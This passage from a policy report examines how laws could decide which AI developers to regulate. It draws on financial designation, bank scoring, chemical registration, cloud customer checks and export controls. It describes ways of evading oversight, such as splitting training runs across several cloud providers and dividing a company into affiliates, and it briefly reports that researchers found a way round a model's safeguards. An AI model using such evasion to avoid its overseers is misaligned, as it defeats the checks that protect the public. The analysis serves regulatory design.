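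Officials can also choose the companies individually. The closest American precedent is section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Under that section, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate firms that are not banks but could damage the financial system if they failed. One such firm, the insurer AIG, nearly failed in 2008.

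The legal test is broad. As the council's notice in the Federal Register explains, it may designate a firm if the firm's financial distress "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability, or if its activities could, because of their size, mix or links with other firms. Designation puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. Under guidance that the council issued in 2012, the process had five steps:

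1. Staff screened for firms with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other measures, such as $20 billion in debt.
2. They reviewed those firms using public information and data from other regulators.
3. The council notified the firms that still caused concern, asked them for information and studied them in depth.
4. It voted on a proposed designation, and the firm could request a hearing.
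5. A final designation needed two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The firm could then sue, and the council had to reconsider the designation every year.

The council designated four firms, and none of the designations survives.

| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council withdrew it after the firm sold most of its business |
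| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council withdrew it |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court overturned it |

MetLife, a life insurer, persuaded the court that the council had not followed its own guidance, which said the council would assess how vulnerable a firm was to distress. The council had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would happen next. The judge also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration.

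The ruling is understandable, since an agency should follow its published guidance, but having to show that failure is likely makes early designation very difficult. AIG still had a high credit rating in the summer of 2008, weeks before the government rescued it. An AI regulator would find it even harder to show that failure is likely, because advanced AI lacks the long record of failures that regulators can use to estimate probabilities for banks and insurers. If a statute lets officials designate developers, it should state whether they must estimate the chance of a disaster or only its possible size.

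The council has since changed its approach with each administration. Its 2019 guidance required a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely the firm was to fail. The 2023 guidance dropped both. In March 2026 the council proposed to restore them, in line with the MetLife ruling, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). It would also read "threat" more narrowly, to mean damage to financial markets bad enough to severely harm the wider economy. The council would try to address the risky activity across the whole industry before designating any firm, and it would tell a firm under review how it could avoid designation.

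Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would reduce the threat of designation. Jonathan Gould, who oversees national banks and worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, supports the proposal. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, he argues that a cost-benefit analysis would help show whether bank-like regulation reduces the risk a firm poses. That would be a fair question to ask about an AI company as well as an insurer.

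The 2026 version is not yet final, as far as the public record shows. In July, the U.S. Treasury (2026) reported that the council was still working on it after hearing a summary of the public comments. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, describes votes only on the budget and the minutes of the previous meeting.

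The council has hardly used the power. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial regulators, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were watching for risks, and suggested changing the charter.

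Section 113 had some effect. GE Capital's owner sold most of the business partly to escape Federal Reserve supervision, and a smaller GE Capital posed less danger to others. But the process was slow even when officials wanted to use it. MetLife entered the in-depth review in July 2013 and received its final designation 17 months later. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of more than four in that time.

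This record is evidence against relying on official designation, but it is much weaker evidence against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because their sample statute covers a company as soon as it spends or plans to spend $1 billion, without a vote.

### A score for global banks

International bank rules reduce the discretion by using a score. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, compares the world's largest banks in five categories. For each one, it calculates the bank's share of the total for the whole sample, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The categories carry equal weight:

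score = 20% × (size + links with other financial firms + services that are hard to replace + complexity + cross-border activity)

Most categories combine several measures. Complexity, for instance, includes the face value of derivatives that banks trade privately with each other. A bank that scores at least 130 must hold extra capital equal to at least 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk. The requirement rises to 1.5 per cent at a score of 230 and 2 per cent at 330, with higher bands above that.

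A made-up bank shows how this works, and how the bank might respond.

| Category | Share during the year | Share on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 180 | 180 |
| Links with other financial firms | 150 | 150 |
| Services that are hard to replace | 90 | 90 |
| Complexity | 160 | 130 |
| Cross-border activity | 90 | 90 |
| **Score** | **134** | **128** |
| **Extra capital** | **1 per cent** | **None** |

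If the bank has $600 billion in risk-weighted assets, the difference is $6 billion in capital. It can get from 134 to 128 before the end of the year by cancelling derivatives that offset each other, then build up new ones in January.

Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank, in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. Banks with more to gain from a lower systemic-importance score made larger reductions. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve reported in 2020 that the largest American banks similarly cut their derivatives in the fourth quarter. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year.

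AI companies would find this trick harder because revenue and research spending accumulate over a full year, so a quiet December makes little difference. But a company could do the same with a measure taken on one day, such as the number of chips it controls, by letting some rental contracts lapse for a week.

A score for AI developers could combine compute, research spending, users and test results, so that a company could not avoid designation by keeping just one of them low. The Basel score for banks measures each bank's share of a total, so it stays the same if every bank doubles in size. This weakness matters more for AI than for banking, since a similar score would not change if every AI developer's models became twice as dangerous. In 2015 the Federal Reserve added a second formula with fixed multipliers, under which a bank's score does rise when the whole industry grows. Banks have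 complained that ordinary inflation raises it too.

### Revenue or research spending

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies have to calculate it anyway and auditors often examine it. Research spending involves more judgement. For example, a company might use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and would have to decide how to divide the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition also requires a judgement about purpose, because it covers only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing abilities comparable to human cognition.

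But revenue measures sales, and the most worrying developer may not be selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned no product before it had built superintelligence. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations. If such a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model but had no revenue, it would have only the lighter duties in California. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to produce even the basic report until it released a model to outsiders.

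New York's legislature originally chose a spending test because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The first version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but New York gave up a test that worked better for laboratories without customers.

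Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to developers above 10^25 operations that have either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Four invented companies show how the three approaches differ.

| Company | SB 53's large tier | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion in AI revenue, $2 billion in AI research and a 10^26 model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
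| Laboratory with no revenue, $1.5 billion in AI research and a 10^26 model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue, almost none from AI, $200 million in AI research and a 10^26 model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue, $40 million in AI research and a distilled model of 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

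SB 53 covers the retailer because it counts all revenue, including grocery sales. This is defensible, since the retailer can afford to write a safety framework and has trained a very large model. More oddly, a private university that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations could count as a large frontier developer in California because of its tuition fees and hospital income. California, unlike New York, does not exempt accredited universities doing academic research, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

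Leaving out the laboratory without revenue is the more serious mistake, and a legislature could correct it by adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test. None of the three approaches covers the start-up.

### Affiliates

Any threshold based on money gives a company a reason to divide itself. A developer with $1.6 billion in research spending could split it equally between two subsidiaries, leaving each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tests for common control in banking law and for integrated businesses in labor law. With so few companies near the frontier, a sham would also be obvious. But their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", so a real statute should explicitly include affiliates.

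SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a hedge fund's owner also controls an AI laboratory, the fund's revenue counts. A minority investor's revenue generally does not count, even if the investor supplies all the laboratory's chips, unless its rights amount to control. The act does not set a percentage of shares that constitutes control.

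SB 53's affiliate rule covers revenue but not compute. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. Suppose one subsidiary uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and a sister company uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Together they have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the model, but on a literal reading neither has used enough to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, since the act counts later modifications toward a model's total. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding up affiliates' compute too.

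### Unknown developers and gradual change

Official designation doesn't work for unknown developers, because officials have to identify a company before they can name it. A spending threshold works better because it covers any company that meets it, and spending a billion dollars leaves records with investors, cloud providers and tax authorities. A private company's research budget may still be secret, so the law needs to give the regulator a way to obtain it. A high threshold deliberately excludes small developers. Lowering it enough to cover a start-up that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars would also cover much of the software industry.

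A company trigger can do better than a compute threshold on the gradual-onset test. Once a company is covered, the law can require a risk report every three or six months, whether or not anything dramatic has happened. Five successive small improvements would all appear in those reports, even if each model took less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 loses most of this advantage because it ties a large developer's framework to its "frontier models", so Anthropic's framework duties do not cover Claude models below that threshold. A company trigger passes the test only if its duties are company-wide, and only for risks that develop inside large companies. Section 113 allows officials to act on a gradual build-up of risk, but they have to agree that it has gone far enough, and they have not designated any new firm since 2014.

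## Registration and notice before development

Under a registration duty, unlike designation, anyone who wants to begin an activity must first tell the authority, and starting without doing so is an offence even if no harm follows. Car owners, pesticide makers and companies that sell shares to the public register on this basis. Because starting the activity triggers the duty, it applies even to developers nobody has heard of. Whether the authority learns of them depends largely on who else has to check that they have registered.

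### A register for frontier models

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national register of the most advanced AI models, which she first suggested with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. She argues that governments cannot decide what to regulate until they know what exists, and that private companies hold most of this knowledge.

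Any developer, domestic or foreign, would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. The three authors suggested a first threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because government knowledge ran out there, without claiming that danger began there, and they expected it to move. The developer would disclose:

- the model's training compute, number of parameters and quantity of training data
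- the nature and sources of that data
- the tests it had run on the model's behavior and safety
- what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks

Only the government would see this. The developer would not have to pass any test or meet any standard, but it would face penalties for fraud or serious omissions.

Businesses that buy a model or pay to use one would also have to check that it is registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Those that failed to check would face a penalty, so an unregistered model would have few lawful commercial customers. The government could suspend a registration to stop a model's use quickly, for example after one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for. Software might then have to confirm the registration every time a customer's program called the model.

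Hadfield's trigger is deployment, which leaves out a model that its developer uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach during OpenAI's testing showed that this gap is real. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make the training run the trigger instead. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval to start. Notice before training covers internal models, but the developer can report less at that point because nobody has yet seen what the model can do.

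### Filing duties now in force

China has the most developed system, and Hadfield notes that it has registers for both algorithms and chatbots. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could do the same have needed a filing and a security assessment. A 2024 draft standard would require a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly", so the Chinese process works more like a license than the register Hadfield wants. The trigger is offering a service to the public in China, so a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house has nothing to file under these rules, however capable the model is.

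In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Hadfield found no AI-specific register in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report large training runs, including planned ones. California's SB 53 does not require developers to notify anyone of a training run.

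### Ninety days' notice for a new chemical

American chemical law shows what happens when notice turns into approval. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) sets out the following steps for a company that wants to make or import a new chemical.

1. At least 90 days before it starts, the company sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice describing the chemical, the planned volume, the uses and the likely exposure. It must include any health and environmental data it has, but it usually does not have to run new tests.
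2. Within five working days, EPA announces the notice publicly, normally naming only the general class of chemical.
3. EPA reviews the notice. It can extend the 90 days by up to 90 more if it has a good reason.
4. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start at once. If the information is insufficient, or the chemical may present such a risk, EPA must issue an order limiting or prohibiting its manufacture or use. If EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it.
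5. If EPA misses the deadline, it refunds the fee, but the company still cannot start.

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 to require EPA to decide on every notice. Before then, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination on only about 20 per cent of submissions and let the rest go to market without one. The amendments therefore increased its workload about fivefold.

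The agency has never caught up. It completed 216 notices in the 2024 fiscal year and had 427 pending in April 2025, about two years' work at that rate. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review in May 2026. Of these, 416 had passed 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which also counted exemption requests, put the backlog at 571 in June, down from 584 in January.

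Companies cause some of the delay. For 136 of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, EPA was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. Funding is also a recurring problem. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that EPA's power to charge fees for reviews would have expired at the end of September 2026 if Congress had not extended it in a stopgap spending law.

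The reviews change what companies may do. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA closed 2,267 notices. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and it blocked 23. Companies withdrew the other 466 notices. Most of EPA's influence therefore comes from the conditions it attaches, such as protective equipment for workers or a toxicity test once production reaches a certain volume.

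Delays would cause a problem for an AI regulator that copied this system that they do not cause for EPA, since a chemical is the same substance after two years in a queue. At the eight-month halving rate, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to an eighth in two years, so by the time officials decided on one developer's model, many others could afford to build an equally capable one.

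### Reopening a cleared substance

An order under TSCA binds only the company that sent the notice. Once that company starts production, the chemical is no longer new, and a competitor could make it without meeting the order's conditions. EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule, as its *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains. The rule lists uses outside the original conditions, and anyone who wants to begin one must give EPA 90 days' notice and wait for a review. In writing the rule, EPA considers the expected volume, how much the use changes the type of exposure and increases exposure, and how companies will make, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

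EPA can also write a rule for a chemical it has just found unlikely to be harmful, if some other use might be a concern later. It published 64 such final rules in the first half of 2026. It can write rules for older substances too. EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration Finalizes Rule to Prevent Inactive PFAS from Reentering Commerce* describes a rule on 329 long-lasting fluorine compounds that nobody had made or processed in the United States since June 2006. A company that wants to start making or processing one again must now notify EPA first.

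The word "new" limits what such a rule can cover, though. Inhance Technologies had for decades treated plastic containers with fluorine, a process that also created some of these compounds. EPA first told the company that a significant new use rule covered the process in March 2022, according to the court's opinion by Judge Wilson (2024). EPA later ordered Inhance to stop producing the compounds. The court threw out the orders, holding that a decades-old process could not be a significant new use, according to Justia's *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024). It rejected EPA's argument that a use was new if the agency had not previously known about it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA*. The court left EPA free to use a different section of the act, which requires the agency to weigh costs against benefits.

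A trigger that applies only to new activity misses developers who were already doing the same thing unnoticed. An AI law should therefore also set a date by which existing developers must register, as REACH did for existing chemicals.

Significant new use rules would otherwise suit AI rather well. A register entry could list the conditions a developer described, for instance that only the developer runs the model, that certain safeguards are in place, and that each task uses no more than a certain amount of inference compute. Publishing the weights, removing the safeguards or allowing ten times as much inference compute per task would then require a new notice, from the developer or from anyone else. This would catch some gradual changes that a single notice misses. But somebody has to anticipate and quantify each change, and a model that slowly improves because outsiders write better software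 around it may never breach a listed condition.

### No data, no market

Europe's REACH lets companies start much sooner. Its Article 5, "No data, no market", bars anyone from making or selling a substance that needs registration until they have registered it, as REACH Online's *Registration of Substances* shows. Under *Common provisions for all registrations* (2020), the European Chemicals Agency has three weeks to check that the file is complete, without assessing the quality of the data. If the agency raises no objection in that time, the company may start, according to the article on *Manufacturing and import of substances*.

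| System | What the authority must do first | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | Nothing, in most cases | The company starts after 90 days |
| TSCA since 2016 | Decide on the risk | The company waits |
| REACH | Check that the file is complete | The company starts after three weeks |
| Hadfield's register | Record the disclosure | The developer deploys, but may face suspension later |

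REACH avoids long waits for registration, but it lets in some bad data. In 2025 the agency carried out 214 compliance checks, covering about 1,200 registrations, and sent 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). Gaps are probably less common across all registrations, because the agency often picks files where it suspects one. It also received 241 replies that year, some to older requests, and judged 70 per cent of them sufficient.

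The agency also has little power over a company that ignores it. It cannot revoke a firm's registration for failing to comply with a final request for data, according to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*. National authorities have to enforce the request instead. A planned revision would have allowed revocation and made registrations expire after ten years, according to ChemRadar's *EU REACH Comprehensive Revision Plan (REACH 2.0) Put on Hold*. In April 2026 the Commission said it would not pursue that revision in its current term, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. Companies are also slow to update their files, a problem the agency raised in its latest report on the law, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

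For most AI models, quick registration with a power to suspend looks better than a wait for approval. The model goes into use within weeks, and officials can still stop it if the disclosures prove false or a danger appears. Hadfield's register has the suspension power that REACH lacks. Open-weight models are an exception, because suspension does little once people have downloaded the weights. If a legislature wants a waiting period, it should probably put it before the release of weights.

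### Suppliers that see developers first

A register fails if a developer does not know about it or ignores it. But the developer still has to get its chips from somewhere, and it usually deals with several companies that could notice it before any regulator does.

| Supplier | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer, the number of chips and where they go | Resale, and who rents the chips later |
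| Data center | Power use, heat and the tenant's name | What the computation is for |
| Cloud provider | The customer, chip-hours and network use | Work on other clouds or on the customer's own machines |
| Model host | The published model and the account that uploaded it | Training, and any model nobody publishes there |

The law can require these suppliers to identify their customers, report large ones, or refuse anyone without a registration number. Banks already identify their customers under "know your customer" rules.

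On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commerce Secretary would define which models had to be reported and publish the technical details separately. Law firms warned about the proposal's breadth, and Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it would also cover services that have little to do with training AI, such as looking up domain names.

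Comments closed in April 2024, and the proposal then stalled. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, it rested on two executive orders. One was Biden's AI order, whose revocation removed much of the basis for the training reports. The other, a 2021 order on hacking that Trump signed at the end of his first term, still supports the identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a text from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* (2026), from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, still described the final rule as pending, and there is no sign that Commerce has issued it since. The nearest binding duty is the November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips.

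Biden's order also required reports on large computing clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second with fast networking, which was too high to catch every frontier run. The 25,000 chips that could reach 10^26 operations in 116 days have a combined top speed of 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second, a quarter of the threshold. A cluster threshold therefore needs to be low enough to cover developers who train on smaller clusters for longer.

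### Three hard cases

**A newcomer rents from several clouds.** Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, which takes about 69 million chip-hours on the assumptions used earlier. It rents from five providers in turn and moves a saved copy of the partly trained model from one to the next, which avoids training across the slow links between distant data centers. Each provider supplies only 2 × 10^25 operations, so a duty to report customers who reach 10^26 never applies.

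Ansari describes an early-warning remedy proposed by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours and flag when the total reached set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If providers had to report at a tenth of the threshold, all five providers would report the start-up, and an office that received the reports could add them up. The start-up would then need more than ten providers to stay hidden, and few clouds can supply 25,000 chips at once.

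The same method works less well with a threshold of 10^25. A tenth of that is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour, and many ordinary customers spend that much. The reporting office would also have to recognise when several companies belong to one customer, so providers would need to record each company's ultimate owner. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed an American start-up.

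The Chinese company Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November 2026. An American rule requiring notice before training would have been hard to enforce against a training run in China. Hadfield's register could still apply to the model in the American market, because a cloud company that sold access to it would have to check that it was registered. If Moonshot had not registered it, the cloud company would have to drop the model or persuade Moonshot to file.

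Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself, without buying from anyone, should have to check that the model is registered, and notes that open-weight models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 was trained with about a sixth of the 2 × 10^25 operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, so a threshold just above GPT-4 would have exempted it.

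Another answer is to follow TSCA, which treats an import like domestic manufacture and makes the importer file. An AI law could require registration by the first company that offers a foreign model commercially in the country. That company would know less about the model than its developer. It could learn the number of parameters from the published weights but not the amount of training text, so it could not calculate the training compute unless the developer disclosed more. It could still test the model and report the results. Neither registration nor testing would stop a criminal who downloaded the weights on the day they were published.

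Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded open-weight model takes so little computing that no cloud provider would notice. A condition like those in a significant new use rule would legally cover the person who does it, because it binds everyone who makes the listed change. In practice, it would influence companies, which have something to lose. A model host could also refuse to list an unregistered modified version.

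A registration rule would do almost nothing about private use of modified models. The EPA can keep the 329 old compounds off the market because making them takes a factory, whereas making a modified model takes only a computer and a file that thousands of people already have. The last useful trigger for private use is therefore the release of the original weights, and the developer's notice should describe what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

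### Burden, secrecy and evasion

Industry objects that prior notice slows everyone down to catch a few bad cases. The record on new chemicals gives this some support. Valid notices to EPA fell from 450 in the 2017 fiscal year to 192 in 2024, and the American Chemistry Council blames unpredictable reviews for pushing new products abroad. Other causes may have contributed, but companies had not simply switched to the quicker low-volume exemption, because requests for it also fell, from 395 to 234. Governments sometimes respond to delays by reviewing favored applicants first, and EPA now offers priority review for chemicals connected with certain data center projects.

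The objection is much stronger against approval than against registration. Hadfield's disclosures are mostly facts that a careful developer has already written down, and nobody has to wait for an official to assess them. The caseload would also be small at a high threshold. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, whereas EPA receives around 500 chemical notices and exemption requests a year. Belfield expects the burden to stay low because only a handful of companies can afford frontier runs, but he concedes that his proposals lose much of their appeal if algorithms improve significantly. Algorithms have improved significantly, so a register meant to include most leading models would need a lower threshold and would receive many more filings.

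Developers also worry that a register would expose their secrets. Hadfield proposes keeping the disclosures confidential, as tax authorities do with returns, and her list does not include the weights or the details of training methods. A government database covering every leading model would still attract spies. Confidentiality also has a disadvantage for the public, because outside researchers cannot spot false entries if they cannot see them. TSCA has a compromise rule under which a company's claim to secrecy lapses after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. The first claims under that rule began to expire in June 2026. Ten years is far too long for AI, but a limit of one or two years would let outsiders check old entries while protecting current work.

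The last objection is that honest developers will register and dangerous ones will not. The main reply is that suppliers and buyers would also run checks, so a developer that avoided the register would have to find chips and customers without going through those checks. Belfield would go further and let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. He also describes how an auditor could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and investigating those too busy to answer in time. These measures could work against large training runs in countries that cooperate, but they would do very little to stop small runs or someone modifying a model at home.

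Registration makes it easier to prosecute a developer who is found to have evaded it. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the model was above the size threshold and unregistered, not that it was dangerous.

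## Catch-all duties in export control law

A registration duty, like a compute or revenue threshold, covers only what its drafters described in advance. Export control law also has a catch-all duty, which applies to items that are on no control list. An exporter needs a license for even an ordinary item if it knows that the buyer will use the item to make a weapon, or if the government warns it of that risk.

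Governments added these duties because weapons programs learned to buy goods that fell just outside the control lists. If a list covers corrosion-resistant pumps above a certain flow rate, a chemical weapons program can buy two smaller pumps. Iraq bought many unlisted industrial goods for its weapons programs in the 1980s. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced the initiative behind the modern American catch-all.

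### Two ways the American duty begins

The American rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. An exporter whose item is not on the control list must still consider who will use it and what for. The exporter generally needs a license if it knows the item will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them. For some countries, including China and Russia, the license requirement also covers certain military uses and anything for military intelligence.

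"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The bureau can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The bureau's guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter that notices one has to ask questions, and it cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to report bad news.

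The duty can also begin with a letter from the bureau telling a particular company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The duty then applies regardless of what the company knew before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific buyers, the government does not publish them, and broader public rules often follow. Nvidia received one about its best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before the first public limits, and another about the H20 in April 2025.

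The main advantage of a catch-all duty for AI is that nobody has to predict the technology. Suppose a five-person start-up trains a protein-design model with 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of California's threshold, and a foreign laboratory offers to buy the weights. If the start-up learns that the laboratory works for a biological weapons program, it needs a license to send them, even if no official knew that the start-up existed or that such a model was possible.

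A company that runs a model for millions of people knows much less about each of them. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 100 work for foreign weapons programs. A monitoring system flags 90 of those 100, but also one in every thousand harmless users. It therefore flags about 100,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom work for a weapons program. A flag alone doesn't make the company aware of a high probability that a user does. The company would have to investigate further before it knew enough for the duty to apply, and a competent spy would leave little evidence.

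### The European version

Article 4 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has the same two routes, but an exporter's own knowledge has a weaker effect.

| Situation | United States | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter knows of a weapons use | It needs a license | It must notify its national authority, which decides whether it needs one |
| The exporter only suspects one | This counts as knowledge if the exporter is aware of a high probability | Each member state may choose to extend the duty to suspicion |
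| The authority informs the exporter | It needs a license | It needs a license |
| Military uses covered | Certain uses in certain countries, and military intelligence | Uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that someone exported illegally |

The European approach suits an exporter that knows a worrying fact but cannot judge its significance, because officials with access to intelligence make the decision. The American approach puts more of the burden on the exporter, which must stop the sale and apply for a licence.

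Article 4 would be a poor basis for a general ban on foreign access to a model. The national authority has to connect the item with one of the listed uses. EU law also has no equivalent of the American "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

### Named buyers and their subsidiaries

The bureau publishes the names of some buyers so that exporters don't have to identify them on their own. Its Entity List covers foreign companies, institutes and people that officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone sending them the items specified in their listing needs a license. A committee of several departments can add names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous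 vote. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models, has been on the list since January 2025.

A list of names fails the unknown-developer test for the same reason as official designation. It is also easy to avoid, since a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the bureau tried to fix this with the Affiliates Rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The rule adds listed parties' shares together, so a laboratory is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent.

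The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains, the restrictions cover only listed entities and branches that are not legally distinct from them. The catch-all still requires a license for exports to a listed entity's subsidiary, but only if the exporter knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent.

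### The control on model weights

The United States has put AI models on its control list only once. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry for the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would require a license. The bureau reasoned that storing them abroad increased the risk of theft or diversion, even with a trustworthy company in an allied country.

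Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

A license requirement for model weights would have done little about the danger that worried officials in 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when people use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the developer's servers. The requirement would have affected some of the developer's foreign employees but not ordinary foreign users.

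### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. American and British officials had reviewed it before release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute. Within days another company, reportedly Amazon, warned senior US officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

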